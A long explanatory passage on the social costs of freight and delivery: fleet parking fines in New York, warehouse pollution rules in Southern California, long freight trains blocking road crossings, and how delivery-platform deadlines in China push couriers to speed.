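A better argument against the discount is that it most attracts companies that park illegally without a good excuse. Every company in the program pays the same rate, whatever evidence it could have shown a judge. Suppose judges would uphold 90 percent of one fleet's tickets and 40 percent of another's. At $115 a ticket, the first fleet would expect to pay about $104 per ticket after hearings and the second $46, so a fixed fine of $65 would save money only for the first. The program also spares companies the trouble of a hearing, which is itself a deterrent.

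In 2026 the city extended the program to old tickets. Once a year, a company with more than 500 outstanding tickets may now settle them at the reduced rates, except for tickets that a judge has already decided or that carry a late penalty. The rule took effect on April 19, according to the New York City Department of Finance's *Amendment of Stipulated Fine Program and Commercial Abatement Fine Program Rules*. The trucking association TANY (2026) supported several parts of the proposal.

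Two commenters objected that the change would increase double parking and slow buses. In its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, the New York City Department of Finance replied that companies would pay the same on average as they would after a hearing, so the rule created no new incentive. The reply does not address differences between companies or the effort a hearing takes.

For large companies, these fines are an ordinary business expense. *ParkSense* (2026), a paper about helping delivery drivers find parking, cites a figure of $23 million for UPS's parking fines in 2019. By the company's own estimates, about a minute and a half of each US driver's day would cost the same amount over a year. Payments under the two discount programs averaged $54.4 million a year from 2010 to 2018, according to the New York City Independent Budget Office, and came to $52.8 million in the year to June 2025.

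### Cameras on buses

Bus-mounted cameras may deter double parking more than changing the fleet discount would, because they raise the chance of a ticket where double parking delays the most people. New York began using them against double parking on bus routes in 2024. In the year to June 2025, they produced 524,105 double-parking tickets, including 25,862 for vehicles with commercial plates. Fleets get no discount on these tickets.

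The fine starts at $50 and rises with repeat violations. Commercial vehicles were fined an average of $120 per camera ticket, compared with $71 for passenger cars, which suggests that many were repeat offenders. A fleet can avoid the higher fines by changing where it stops on bus routes, and routing software could help by penalizing those stops when it plans routes.

Fines don't add space at the curb, though. If every legal space is full, a driver delivering a heavy parcel can only circle, park far away or double-park. Streetsblog NYC's *FedEx in Your Bike Lane* (2018), published while the city was revising the program, quoted the argument that free long-term parking for private cars takes up room that could be used for loading zones. More loading zones would reduce the time drivers save by double-parking, so a given fine would deter more of it.

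### Pollution near warehouses

A company choosing a warehouse site weighs rent and wages against the cost of driving to customers. Moving closer to customers can reduce total driving but increase traffic near the warehouse. Suppose 100 vans move from a depot 15 miles outside a city to one 3 miles from their delivery areas. Together they drive 2,400 fewer miles a day, but people on the street outside the new depot now have vans passing 200 more times a day, plus the trucks that supply it.

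The Inland Empire, east of Los Angeles, has one of the largest concentrations of warehouses in the United States. Trucks bring goods there from the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, and other trucks take them to stores, parcel depots and the rest of the country. Diesel trucks emit fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which help form smog.

In *Air pollution impacts from warehousing in the United States uncovered with satellite data*, Kerr, Meyer and colleagues (2024) combined the locations of nearly 150,000 US warehouses with traffic data and satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide. Nitrogen dioxide levels near warehouses were nearly 20 percent higher on average. Truck traffic and nitrogen dioxide both increased with the number of warehouses in an area and with their loading docks and parking spaces. The warehouses were disproportionately in communities of color.

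The link with loading docks makes it more likely that trucks serving the warehouses caused part of the increase. But warehouses often stand near freeways, rail yards and factories, which pollute the same air. The satellite also measures the gas in a column of air from the ground up, in the early afternoon, and can't distinguish neighboring streets. The study is evidence that warehouse areas have dirtier air, but it doesn't show how much one warehouse adds at a particular house or how many people became ill.

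### Rule 2305

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution in Orange County and large parts of Los Angeles, Riverside and San Bernardino counties. Its Rule 2305, adopted in 2021, treats a warehouse as an "indirect source", meaning a place that attracts polluting vehicles even if the building itself emits little. According to the district, the rule covers warehouses with at least 100,000 square feet of indoor space, or about 4,000 buildings.

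Each year, a warehouse operator has to earn a number of points that depends on its truck traffic:

points = weighted truck trips × 0.0025 × annual factor

A tractor-trailer trip counts 2.5 times as much as a trip by a smaller truck, and arriving and leaving count as separate trips. The annual factor rose in steps and reached 1 for the last group of warehouses in 2026. Operators can earn points by buying or using cleaner trucks, installing chargers or solar panels, or paying for air filters in nearby homes and schools. Those who fall short pay $1,000 per missing point plus a 6.25 percent administrative fee. *Warehouse Compliance Intelligence*, a compliance firm's worksheet, uses the same basis.

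For example, a warehouse that receives 100 tractor-trailers a day for 300 days a year has 60,000 trips, because arrivals and departures are counted separately. These count as 150,000 weighted trips, so the operator owes 375 points. If it earns no points, it pays $375,000, or nearly $400,000 with the administrative fee, which is about $13.30 per truck visit.

The rule therefore puts a price on truck visits, but the price doesn't depend on how many homes the truck passes. It gives operators a reason to use cleaner trucks, but not to choose a site or route farther from people. Some of the options also differ in whom they help. An air filter protects the family that gets it but doesn't reduce emissions, and rooftop solar panels do little for the air beside the loading dock.

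The California Trucking Association sued in 2021, arguing that federal law overrode the rule and that the fee was an unlawful tax. A federal court rejected the challenge in December 2023. In 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency approved the rule as part of California's federal air quality plan, which makes the rule enforceable under federal law.

### Results so far

Many operators failed to file the required reports in the first years, and the district stepped up enforcement in 2024. The Hydrogen Fuel Cell Partnership's *Warehouse Actions and Investments to Reduce Emissions (WAIRE) Mitigation Program* reports that operators had paid the district about $60 million in fees since the rule's adoption.

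Across 4,000 warehouses, that averages $15,000 each for the whole period. The busy warehouse in the example would owe more than that in a month if it earned no points. Most operators must therefore have earned points in other ways, owed very little or failed to comply. The fee total is not enough to determine which explanation matters most or how much cleaner the air became.

Residents have waited a long time for the fees to pay for anything. The district only started taking grant applications in October 2026, and the first round closes on December 15. The money is for projects that reduce nitrogen oxides or diesel particles at warehouses and in surrounding communities (Banks, Perch-Ahern and Charnley, 2026, *South Coast AQMD Aims to Keep WAIRE Mitigation Program Rollout "Simple"*). A grant in 2027 can't undo the air pollution that people breathed in 2022, so residents benefit more when warehouses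 earn points at the time than when they pay the fee.

A good test of the rule would compare truck emissions at warehouses just above 100,000 square feet with those just below. The two groups should be similar except that the rule covers only one of them. Counting trucks by type at the gates before and after the rule began to apply to each warehouse would also show whether operators had switched to cleaner vehicles.

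### Cost and relocation

Trucking and warehouse companies objected that the rule would raise the price of goods and drive warehouses out of the region. The second objection is also environmental, since trucks would drive farther from the ports if warehouses moved to the desert or Nevada.

The $13.30 fee is small compared with the cost of moving goods. If a trailer carries 1,000 parcels, the fee adds a little over a cent per parcel. At an assumed running cost of $2 a mile, a warehouse that moved to avoid the fee would lose money if the move added more than about 7 miles to each round trip. Few warehouses are close enough to the district's border for a move to save money.

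The objection is stronger for a company already considering cheaper land elsewhere, because even a small fee could tip the decision. If cleaner trucks would cost a company more than the fee, it can pay the fee instead, which limits its cost of complying. A count of warehouse openings and closings on both sides of the border would be better evidence than this arithmetic, but it would have to account for changes in rents and port trade, which also affect where companies build.

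### Truck routes and permits

California's AB 98, a 2024 law, instead regulates where new warehouses go and how trucks reach them. Since January 1, 2026, cities and counties have had to apply design standards when they approve new or expanded warehouses. Loading docks at large warehouses near homes, schools or other sensitive places must generally be at least 300 feet from the neighboring property in industrial areas, and at least 500 feet on land that needed rezoning.

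The law also requires local governments to designate truck routes that keep to highways and major roads and avoid residential streets as far as possible. The deadline was January 2026 for the parts of the Inland Empire with the most warehouses and is January 2028 for most other places. A local government that misses its deadline can be fined up to $50,000 every six months.

AB 98 addresses location, which Rule 2305 leaves out. A designated truck route works much like Tyrol's exit bans and needs the same digital maps and police checks. Unlike Rule 2305, however, AB 98's design standards do not apply to existing warehouses that are not expanding.

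The required distances are also modest. Neighbors 300 feet (about 90 meters) away are still well within the range of traffic pollution. Environmental groups had wanted a wider buffer, and an earlier bill proposed 1,000 feet. Local governments complained about the cost of new planning work and the loss of control over land use.

New York's debate has focused on permits for new warehouses. The city's zoning let companies build last-mile warehouses, from which vans deliver to customers, in many industrial areas without special review. Several opened close together in neighborhoods such as Red Hook in Brooklyn. In 2024 the mayor's office agreed to develop a special permit for these warehouses, and City Council members proposed an indirect source rule similar to Southern California's.

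Requiring permits would let the city consider the combined traffic of several warehouses before approving another. But a warehouse refused a site near its customers could open in New Jersey instead, and its vans would then drive farther through other people's neighborhoods. The city could avoid some of this by approving sites beside highways or on the waterfront, with conditions on truck routes and hours. It would still need a charge or an emissions rule for warehouses already open.

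## Long freight trains and blocked road crossings

Moving freight by train generally emits much less greenhouse gas than moving it by truck, but a long train can block several of a town's roads at once. The largest US railroads have lengthened their trains over the past two decades to cut costs, which does nothing for the people waiting at the crossings. Courts have stopped states from limiting how long a stopped train may block a crossing, and the federal government sets no limit.

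### Longer trains and the operating ratio

Six of the seven largest US freight railroads have adopted a strategy called precision scheduled railroading. It has no single definition, according to *Freight Rail* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Railroads, unions and customers told GAO they associated it with fewer staff, longer trains and fewer assets such as locomotives. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes it as a set of principles, first developed in the late 1990s, for moving the same amount of freight with fewer workers. Under it, railroads standardize the makeup of their trains, spread them over the network and keep equipment in constant use.

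The strategy is meant to lower a railroad's operating ratio, which is its operating costs divided by its revenue. Suppose a line brings in $300,000 a day and costs $195,000 to run, a ratio of 65 percent. The railroad runs three trains of 100 cars, each with a crew of two. Combining them into one train would save four crew shifts. At $600 a shift, that is $2,400 a day, which would lower the ratio to 64.2 percent. Longer trains also let railroads maintain fewer locomotives, according to Transport Topics' *Long Trains Pose Derailment Danger, Report Says*. The ratio doesn't include the time that drivers lose at crossings.

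A railroad can improve its operating ratio while earning less. If the same line drops customers who together pay $30,000 a day and cost $24,000 a day to serve, the ratio falls from 65 to 63.3 percent, but daily profit falls from $105,000 to $99,000. Many of those customers would probably switch to trucks.

Most of this comes from management targets rather than software. All seven railroads told GAO that they ran longer trains to increase efficiency. Managers also closed many of the yards where railroads sort cars by rolling them down a slope. Their number fell from 57 in 1996 to 35 in 2018, according to *Long Freight Trains* (2024) by the National Academies, a nonprofit body that advises the US government. Software does help railroads run long trains. Ian Jefferies, who heads the Association of American Railroads, said that many railroads use it to model the forces in a train before coupling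 the cars (The Times Leader's *Railroads and regulators must address the dangers of long trains, report says* (2024)). Nobody seems to have measured how much planning software adds to train length. A program set to use as few crews as possible will favor long trains, but managers could also have it plan around a maximum length or a list of crossings to keep clear.

### How long a train closes a crossing

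A moving train closes a crossing for as long as it takes to pass, plus the time it takes to lower and raise the gates. A three-mile train at 10 miles an hour takes 18 minutes to pass. If a train stops on the crossing, the road stays closed until the train clears it.

The longest freight trains had reached almost 14,000 feet, about 2.6 miles, by 2021, and around a quarter of all trains exceeded 7,500 feet, according to the National Academies. At 10 miles an hour, a 7,500-foot train takes about 8.5 minutes to clear a crossing.

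Running fewer, longer trains closes crossings less often, as railroads argue, and slightly reduces total closure time because the gates move fewer times. But a longer closure stops more cars and holds each of them longer, so total waiting time grows with the square of the closure's duration. The table compares three one-mile trains with one three-mile train, all at 10 miles an hour, assuming that the gates add a minute per train, five cars arrive every minute and nobody turns around.

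| | Three one-mile trains | One three-mile train |
|---|---|---|
| Total closure (min) | 21 | 19 |
| Cars stopped | 105 | 95 |
| Average wait per stopped car (min) | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| Total waiting time (min) | 368 | 903 |

An ambulance is slightly less likely to be stopped by one three-mile train than by three one-mile trains, but if it is stopped, it waits 9.5 minutes on average instead of 3.5. It may also have no way around the longer train, which blocks more crossings at once. If a town's crossings are half a mile apart, a one-mile train blocks about two at a time and a three-mile train about six.

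Long trains have fewer places to stop without blocking a road. About 70 percent of the North American main-line network has a single track, where one train has to wait in a siding for another to pass. Many sidings and yards were built when trains were shorter. A train may also stop because its yard is full or its crew has reached the legal limit on working hours.

Crews used to "cut" a stopped train by uncoupling it at the crossing and pulling the halves apart. This may no longer be practical on a long train. If the crossing is a mile and a half from the locomotive, a crew member needs about half an hour to walk there, and after recoupling the cars the crew has to restore pressure in the air brakes.

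### Children climbing through trains in Hammond

In Hammond, Indiana, a city of 77,000 people near Chicago, Norfolk Southern's trains often waited between two busy rail junctions, sometimes blocking five or six streets. ProPublica's *As Rail Profits Soar, Blocked Crossings Force Kids to Crawl Under Trains*, published in April 2023, describes dozens of children climbing over, squeezing between or crawling under the cars to get to school. Reporters saw trains cut off routes to the city's schools three times, for four, six and seven hours. To avoid crossing through a train, children had to walk perhaps a mile around it. Trains can start with little warning, and people in other states have lost limbs or died while crossing this way.

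The city also pays for the blockages. Its mayor, Thomas McDermott, said it needs a fully staffed firehouse on each side of the tracks. Bensenville, Illinois, built a second fire station for the same reason. Its fire chief told the National Academies that blocked crossings had delayed fire trucks by 8 to 12 minutes before the second station was built.

Norfolk Southern replied that moving a waiting train could block other railroads' trains at the junctions. Hammond's schools had asked for a timetable so they could plan around the blockages, but the company said its train times varied too much for one to be useful.

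After the investigation, Norfolk Southern agreed to hold its trains east of Hammond, split any that blocked a crossing for more than 40 minutes, and email alerts to local officials. ProPublica found no reports of children climbing through trains when school resumed that August. The company made these changes within months and without building anything, so at least some of the earlier blockages were avoidable.

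The improvement was incomplete. A video later showed a child jumping from a moving train. In 2026 the company said that calls about blocked crossings at the location had fallen by nearly 50 percent, but school employees had just seen children crossing a stopped train elsewhere in the city, according to ProPublica. Calls are also a poor measure, since people may stop calling if they think calling doesn't help. There seem to be no published counts for the crossings farther east, so it is unclear whether some of the problem moved there.

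### Complaints, sensors and train lengths

The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, has collected complaints from the public through a website since 2019. It received more than 28,000 reports of stopped trains in 2022. The site doesn't pass reports on for an immediate response, according to Railway Age's *Blocked Crossing?*. The agency told ProPublica that it shares the data with railroads every month and contacts a company if people report a crossing as blocked on three days in a calendar month.

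The National Academies caution that the results may be skewed, partly because public knowledge of the site varies from place to place. Ten drivers can report the same train, while blockages go unreported in a town where no one knows about the site. The high totals for Texas, Ohio and Illinois could therefore reflect wider knowledge of the site as well as blocked roads.

Sensors give a better count but cover few places. At seven crossings near rail yards in Houston, they recorded 11,700 closures in the summer of 2023. Of these, 20 percent lasted longer than 10 minutes, or about 3.6 long closures per crossing per day. At three crossings in Jacksonville, Florida, 6 percent of 3,440 closures were that long, or about 0.7 per crossing per day. If the summer was typical, the seven Houston crossings alone have about 9,300 long closures a year, a third as many as the complaints from the whole country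 in 2022, so the website must miss most long closures.

Neither source records train lengths, so neither can show whether longer trains are to blame. According to GAO's *Rail Safety* (2019), such data are not public, but two railroads provided figures showing that their average train had grown by about 25 percent since 2008, to 1.2 and 1.4 miles in 2017. A vice president of the engineers' union told ProPublica that long trains were "100% the cause" of the problem. Union Pacific told the National Academies that it had found no correlation between train length, the duration of blockages and the number of complaints it received. The union and the railroad both have a stake in the answer. The National Academies could not confirm whether longer trains had made blockages more or less frequent overall, but concluded that they may be making blockages worse in some places.

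Railroads could largely settle whether long trains stop on roads more often than short ones by comparing train lengths with blockages at a few hundred crossings. They already know how long their trains are and monitor blocked crossings on dashboards.

Mandatory reporting can also miss blockages if the rules are loose. When Canadian Pacific merged with Kansas City Southern, federal regulators required the combined company, CPKC, to report blockages caused by the added traffic. It reported none around Bensenville, apparently because it left out tracks that its trains use but a commuter railroad owns.

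### Ohio's five-minute limit

Many states used to limit how long a train could block a road, often to 10 or 20 minutes. In Hammond, police wrote tickets of about $150 when a train stood at a crossing for more than five minutes. City officials said Norfolk Southern bundled the tickets and negotiated a lower payment. Even at full price, one ticket would have cost far less than the $2,400 a day that the railroad in the earlier example saved by combining trains. The tickets ended after an Indiana court ruled that only the federal government had power over the railroads.

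Ohio also barred trains from blocking a road crossing for more than five minutes. In 2018 the railroad CSX faced five charges over trains serving a Honda factory near Marysville. In *State v. CSX Transp., Inc* (2022), the Supreme Court of Ohio held that federal law overrode the limit. The lead opinion reasoned that the limit "regulates, manages, and governs rail traffic", according to Court News Ohio. In practice, a railroad can comply only by changing the length, speed or timing of its trains. The justices voted 5–2 that the charges should be dismissed, though the five differed on how federal law applied (Railway Age's *SCOTUS Passes on Ohio Grade Crossing Law Dispute*).

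Ohio asked the US Supreme Court to let states fill the gap left by federal rules, and 19 other states and the District of Columbia supported it. *Solicitor General Says Fed. Law Preempts State Train Laws* (Price, 2023) reported that the federal government sided with CSX. In January 2024, the court declined to hear the case without giving reasons. Its refusal leaves the Ohio ruling in force but does not endorse it.

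The Federal Railroad Administration has no rule on how long a train may block a crossing, and no federal agency has a mandate to regulate blockages, according to the National Academies' *Why Experts Are Calling on Congress and Agencies to Improve Rail Safety*. Ohio therefore has no federal limit to enforce, and it is not allowed to enforce its own. Leonia also lost to a higher level of government, but a state official at least had to review its evidence.

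State lawmakers have also tried to cap train length, usually at around 1.5 miles. By April 2023, every such proposal had failed.

### Congress and the 2026 transport bill

In May 2026, a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add the Railway Safety Act to a five-year transport bill, with President Trump's support (Bloomberg Law, *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel*, 2026). As proposed, *Amendment Offered by Mr. Nehls of Texas* (Nehls, 2026) would do little to stop trains from blocking roads. It calls for a study of 20 of the most frequently blocked crossings and requires railroads to run a phone line for reports. The Transportation Department would have to review its safety rules for long trains, but could leave them unchanged if it explained why. The sections on long trains and blocked crossings set no time limit on blockages. They also don't require railroads to give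 the researchers train lengths for each blockage, so the study might not show how train length affects blockages.

The Association of American Railroads (2026) objected that parts of the package would raise costs without addressing a demonstrated safety need. In July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy urged senators to attach the act to the full bill or to a short extension of existing programs. Ogozalek and Marquette (2026) reported that Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs one of the Senate committees involved, was leaning against adding the act to an extension. Congress then extended the programs to December 11, 2026, to allow more time to negotiate the full bill.

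The proposed merger of Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern gives regulators another chance to require reports of every blocked crossing, this time including those on tracks the merged company doesn't own. *Communities shouldn't pay the price for a railroad merger* (Garrett, 2026), an opinion piece by a state legislator, raises the issue of blocked crossings in Trussville, Alabama. More than 100 members of Congress have urged close scrutiny of the merger (Jeans-Gail, 2026, *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*).

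### The trucks that trains replace

The railroads' best argument is that trains keep trucks off the road. Trucks add to congestion and pollute the air near warehouses, so a rule that pushed freight from rail to road could do more harm than the blocked crossings do.

Taking trucks off the road is a reason to move freight by rail, but not necessarily in longer trains. If each rail car carries as much as three trucks, 300 cars replace 900 trucks whether the railroad runs them as one train or three. Longer trains replace more trucks only if lower costs lead to lower prices and win new customers. They can also drive customers away, because cars may wait longer in the yard until there are enough to fill a train. The National Academies declined to estimate the effect on emissions because it was too uncertain whether long trains take freight from trucks or lose it to them.

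### Who pays for the bridge

The usual remedy is a bridge or underpass. Around 1900, many cities could make railroads pay some or all of the cost. Today, much of the money is public. The 2021 infrastructure law provided $3 billion over five years for removing or improving crossings, and the first round gave more than $570 million to projects in 32 states. According to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026) and Holland & Knight (2026), neither the current extension of that law nor the pending House bill continues its guaranteed advance funding. Future grants will therefore depend more on annual budgets.

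Hammond is getting a road bridge, which officials in 2023 expected to cost $14 million. Federal grants were to cover about $10 million, and Norfolk Southern $500,000, or 3.6 percent. The bridge won't open before 2029, and many students would have to walk at least a mile out of their way to use it.

A separate footbridge would have helped them more. The city won a $7.7 million federal grant for it but needed another $2.6 million in local money. McDermott says Norfolk Southern's previous chief executive promised to pay the $2.6 million, which is about eight hours of the company's 2025 profit of $2.9 billion. The company denies the promise and says it contributed $450,000. Nothing was in writing, and the mayor now calls the project dead.

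There is a case for sharing the cost of a bridge, since drivers also benefit when it prevents collisions and delays. McDermott said railroad officials had reminded him that the tracks were there before the city. But that argument is weaker for trains much longer than those that ran as the city grew.

Publicly funded road bridges over the tracks are too expensive to be a general solution. At $14 million per bridge, $3 billion would pay for about 214, or one for every thousand US crossings. When the public pays for a bridge, the railroad gains no new reason to keep the next crossing clear, and it can leave trains under the bridge without holding up drivers.

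A charge for blocked time would give the railroad a reason to keep crossings clear. If it owed $50 for every minute after the first ten, a three-mile train passing at 10 miles an hour would cost it $400, so combining the three trains in the earlier example would still save money. Leaving the train across a road for four hours would cost $11,500, nearly five times the day's saving. Railroads could keep running long trains but would have to find better places to stop them, and the revenue could help pay for footbridges. About 150 North American jurisdictions already use sensors that record when trains block a crossing. But after the Ohio ruling, such a charge would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

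## Meal-delivery deadlines and road safety in China

China has more than 10 million delivery couriers, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026), and those who deliver meals mostly ride electric scooters. Meituan and its rival Ele.me, which now operates as Taobao Shangou, set a deadline for each delivery. For years they cut couriers' pay for late deliveries, and many couriers sped, ran red lights or rode against traffic to save time. Pedestrians and other road users shared the danger but had no say in the deadlines.

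The magazine Renwu drew national attention to the problem in September 2020 with Lai Youxuan's article *外卖骑手，困在系统里* ("Delivery riders, trapped in the system"). Since then the platforms have lengthened some deadlines and stopped fining couriers for lateness, though couriers can still earn more by riding faster.

### From order to deadline

*Batching and Matching for Food Delivery in Dynamic Road Networks* (2020) divides a delivery into four steps: the software assigns a courier, the courier rides to the restaurant, the kitchen prepares the food, and the courier rides to the customer. The kitchen can work during the first two steps, so

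delivery time = max(assignment + ride to restaurant, preparation) + ride to customer

For example, if assignment takes 2 minutes, the first ride 8, the cooking 15 and the second ride 12, the customer waits 27 minutes, because the cooking overlaps with the assignment and the first ride. A platform that allows 3 minutes of slack would set a 30-minute deadline.

Cooking time is especially hard to predict. A Meituan algorithm specialist whom Lai cites explained that even the records of completed orders rarely show how long the restaurant took to prepare the food. If the kitchen in the example needs 20 minutes, the courier has 10 minutes left for a 12-minute ride. Couriers can do little about a slow kitchen or a crowded elevator, so they try to make up the time on the road.

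Platforms also bundle orders. *Emerging Optimization Problems for Distribution in Same-day Delivery* (2024) describes a method that delays assigning an order in case another arrives that the same courier could carry. Meituan usually sent orders in groups of three or five. A group of five requires ten stops, which can be ordered in 10!/2⁵ = 113,400 ways because the courier has to collect each meal before delivering it.

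Better planning can reduce traffic. Meituan said in 2017 that improvements to its software let four couriers do the work of five. But a delay at one stop makes every later order in the bundle late, so a courier carrying five meals has more to gain from running a red light than a courier carrying one.

### How speeding shortens the next deadline

A former Meituan station manager told Lai that the maximum time allowed for a three-kilometer delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Across the industry, the average delivery in 2019 took 10 minutes less than three years earlier. In October 2019, the app gave one Ele.me courier in Beijing 30 minutes for a two-kilometer trip, for which the courier had always had at least 32 minutes before.

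Sun Ping, who studies couriers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, described how couriers unintentionally help shorten their own deadlines. They hurry to avoid penalties, and the platform records their faster delivery times. An algorithm trained on those data then predicts shorter delivery times, and the deadlines tighten again.

Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes for a courier who obeys the law and 25 for one who doesn't, and the platform sets the deadline 3 minutes above the recent average. If everyone obeys the law, the deadline is 33 minutes. If couriers break the law on 40 percent of trips, the average falls to 28 minutes and the deadline to 31. This leaves less time for slow kitchens, so more couriers start breaking the law. Once they break it on more than 60 percent of trips, the deadline drops below 30 minutes and a law-abiding courier will usually be late. When everyone breaks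 the law, the deadline is 28 minutes, and it falls further only if couriers get faster scooters.

This result can occur without anyone intending it when the data include how long a trip took but not whether the courier rode the wrong way down a street. A platform could prevent it by removing trips with known violations from the data, or by never setting a deadline shorter than a legal trip takes.

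Lai's figures fit Sun's explanation but don't prove it. The station manager remembered three notices from Meituan about speeding up deliveries, so managers may have ordered some of the cuts directly. Better bundling and a growing number of couriers could also have shortened delivery times legally. The platforms' algorithm teams declined to discuss their systems with Lai.

There is more direct evidence that some deadlines assumed illegal riding from the start. One courier had a screenshot of a Meituan route that went against traffic for nearly two kilometers. A video blogger who worked for Meituan for a few days found that the app gave walking directions, which ignore one-way traffic, and based the delivery time on the shortest route.

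### Couriers and the people they hit

Many of the victims are couriers themselves, who work under the platform's direction. Others are third parties, such as pedestrians.

In February 2018, an Ele.me courier speeding in a bicycle lane hit Li Mouqiu, a founder of emergency medicine in Shanghai. Li died a month later. In May 2019, a courier in Jiangxi province hit a pedestrian and left him in a vegetative state.

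Injured pedestrians could also struggle to get compensation. Lai describes a Meituan courier who broke a man's leg on the first day of work. The delivery station had not yet bought insurance and offered to persuade the courier to pay in installments. It agreed to cover the medical bills only after the injured man's boss contacted a senior Meituan manager. In another case, an insurer had still not paid after a year, and the courier took out an online loan to pay for the pedestrian's treatment.

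Fast scooters make these collisions worse. None of the roughly 30 couriers in Lai's investigation had a scooter that met the national standard, which limits speed to 25 km/h. Their scooters typically reached about 40 km/h, which gives them about two and a half times the kinetic energy they would have at the limit. Deadlines are only part of the reason couriers ride such fast scooters. A shop assistant told CCTV News, in *两分钟就能解除限速？* (2026), that most buyers, including people who aren't couriers, ask about removing the speed limiter.

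### What the police figures show

In 2017, Shanghai had 117 crashes involving parcel and meal couriers, which killed 9 people and injured 134, according to Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020). Caixin Global (2020) reported 325 crashes in the first half of 2019, with 5 deaths and 324 injuries. Ele.me's couriers were in 111 of them and Meituan's in 109, according to Yao's *Delivery riders trending for wrong reasons*.

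The annual rate of crashes therefore rose more than fivefold, but deaths barely increased, from 9 a year to an annual rate of 10. There was one death for every 13 crashes in 2017 and one for every 65 in 2019. The police had probably started recording more minor crashes, so the fivefold increase is not a reliable measure of the danger. The number of deliveries also grew, which would have caused more crashes even if deadlines hadn't changed. The totals also don't separate couriers from the people they hit.

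Figures from other cities show that the problem is serious but don't establish its cause. In seven months of 2018, police in Chengdu recorded nearly 10,000 traffic violations by couriers and 155 casualties. Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, has 65,000 to 70,000 couriers. In the first half of 2026, they had 65,300 recorded violations and more than 6,800 crashes, or about one crash for every ten couriers, according to CCTV News's *缓解骑手“时间焦虑” 外卖“红灯停表”试点满月成效显著* (2026).

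Sun told Lai that shorter delivery times were "certainly" the most important reason for the growing number of crashes. Sun had met nearly a hundred couriers over four years, so this is an informed judgment, but interviews can't show how many crashes longer deadlines would have prevented.

### Other reasons to hurry

Paying couriers per order encourages speeding even without a deadline. One courier in Shanghai estimated that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders he could deliver in a day. A courier with ten years' experience in Suzhou admitted to Ziniu News that he sometimes ran red lights to take more orders and earn more (*美团骑手恳谈会在苏州举办，“红灯停表”上线20天*, 2026).

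Ratings add to the pressure. Police in Quanzhou found that most couriers they stopped blamed the rush to finish orders and the fear of bad reviews, according to Quanzhou Net's *送餐再急 安全第一 交警整治骑手违法守护平安* (2026). A Meituan courier told Lai that the customer's app had shown an arrival time 10 minutes earlier than his own deadline, so he could be on time and still face an angry customer.

Competition gives platforms a reason to promise fast delivery. China Labour Bulletin's *Food delivery workers need a trade union to push for real change* (2020) blames the "cutthroat competition" between Meituan and Ele.me that began in earnest in 2016. Restaurants wanted speed too, and a Meituan employee who recruited them said they chose between delivery stations partly by how quickly couriers arrived.

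Inexperience also matters. Workers' Daily, in *配送遇红灯计时即暂停，骑手“超时焦虑”迎来新解* (2026), cites a 2024 national survey in which the main reasons for running red lights were lack of skill, taking on too many orders and unexpected delays such as slow kitchens. The last two are more closely connected to deadlines than the survey's wording suggests, since a slow kitchen matters less to a courier with time to spare.

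Meituan told The Nation that it gave couriers regular safety training, required insurance and provided technology such as smart headsets. None of the Meituan couriers interviewed for the article, *China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm*, had received a headset.

### From fines to points

Ele.me and Meituan responded to the Renwu investigation within a day or so. According to Chuang (2020), a group that translated the article into English, Ele.me let customers offer to wait another 5 or 10 minutes, which critics said shifted the responsibility to customers. Sixth Tone reported that Ele.me would also stop punishing couriers with good records for late deliveries, and that Meituan would add an eight-minute buffer.

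In July 2021, seven government agencies told platforms to set performance targets at moderate values rather than use the "strictest algorithm". Moderate values make it harder for speeding to shorten the targets. In the earlier example, a target based on the fastest tenth of trips would fall from 30 minutes to 25 once couriers broke the law on a tenth of trips, while a target based on the median trip would not fall until they did so on half.

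That September, Meituan said it calculated four time estimates for each order and used the longest. This protects couriers if one estimate is too short, but it doesn't protect them if couriers' speeding has shortened all four.

Since March 2022, China's rules on recommendation algorithms have required platforms to protect the pay and rest of the workers they assign jobs to. In an enforcement campaign from November 2024 to February 2025, the authorities addressed road safety more directly, telling platforms not to shorten delivery times so much that lateness, traffic violations and crashes increased.

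In 2022, Meituan began replacing late-delivery fines with a points system for couriers attached to its delivery stations. In December 2024, it began doing the same for couriers who choose their own orders, starting in Quanzhou, and the system now applies nationwide. Zhao Wenqi (2026), in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*, describes the system, which resembles the points on a driver's license. Couriers lose points for late deliveries, and those with too few must attend training or stop taking orders for a time. Taobao Shangou has also introduced points.

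In November 2026, China's official trade union federation announced agreements with 18 delivery, ride-hailing and freight companies on work rules and algorithms. The agreements with Meituan and Taobao Shangou include an end to fines for lateness, which makes it harder for either company to bring the fines back when competition increases.

Late deliveries can still cost couriers money under a points system. Under the old rules, a courier who chose his own orders could lose half the delivery fee, or 3 yuan on a 6-yuan delivery, for being one second late. If 50 late deliveries now led to a day's suspension and cost the courier 200 yuan in earnings, each would cost 4 yuan on average. But an occasional late delivery costs nothing under the points system, so a courier who is rarely late has less reason to run a red light.

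Couriers still face indirect penalties. In *全国首创！江苏苏州外卖骑手等红灯不计入配送时间* (2026), one courier told Voice of China that Meituan and other platforms assess the punctuality of each area and station, and that missing the target can reduce pay. Another said that more than half of his orders would be late if he didn't run red lights.

Meituan's app also reminds couriers to rest after 8 hours with orders in hand and logs them off after 12, according to Yun Fei (2026), in *美团推进算法治理优化*. Tired couriers endanger others, so limiting their hours should help pedestrians as well, unless couriers continue on a rival's app.

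Deadlines now vary more with conditions. A courier in Tianjin told Xinhua, in *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026), that couriers got about 50 minutes in heavy rain for orders normally due in 30.

### Stopping the clock at red lights

Suzhou's police and Meituan introduced a more precise correction to delivery deadlines on July 31, 2026. The city shares traffic-signal data for 1,100 junctions, and Meituan compares the data with each courier's location. When a courier waits at a red light, the app adds the waiting time to the deadline of every order that courier is carrying.

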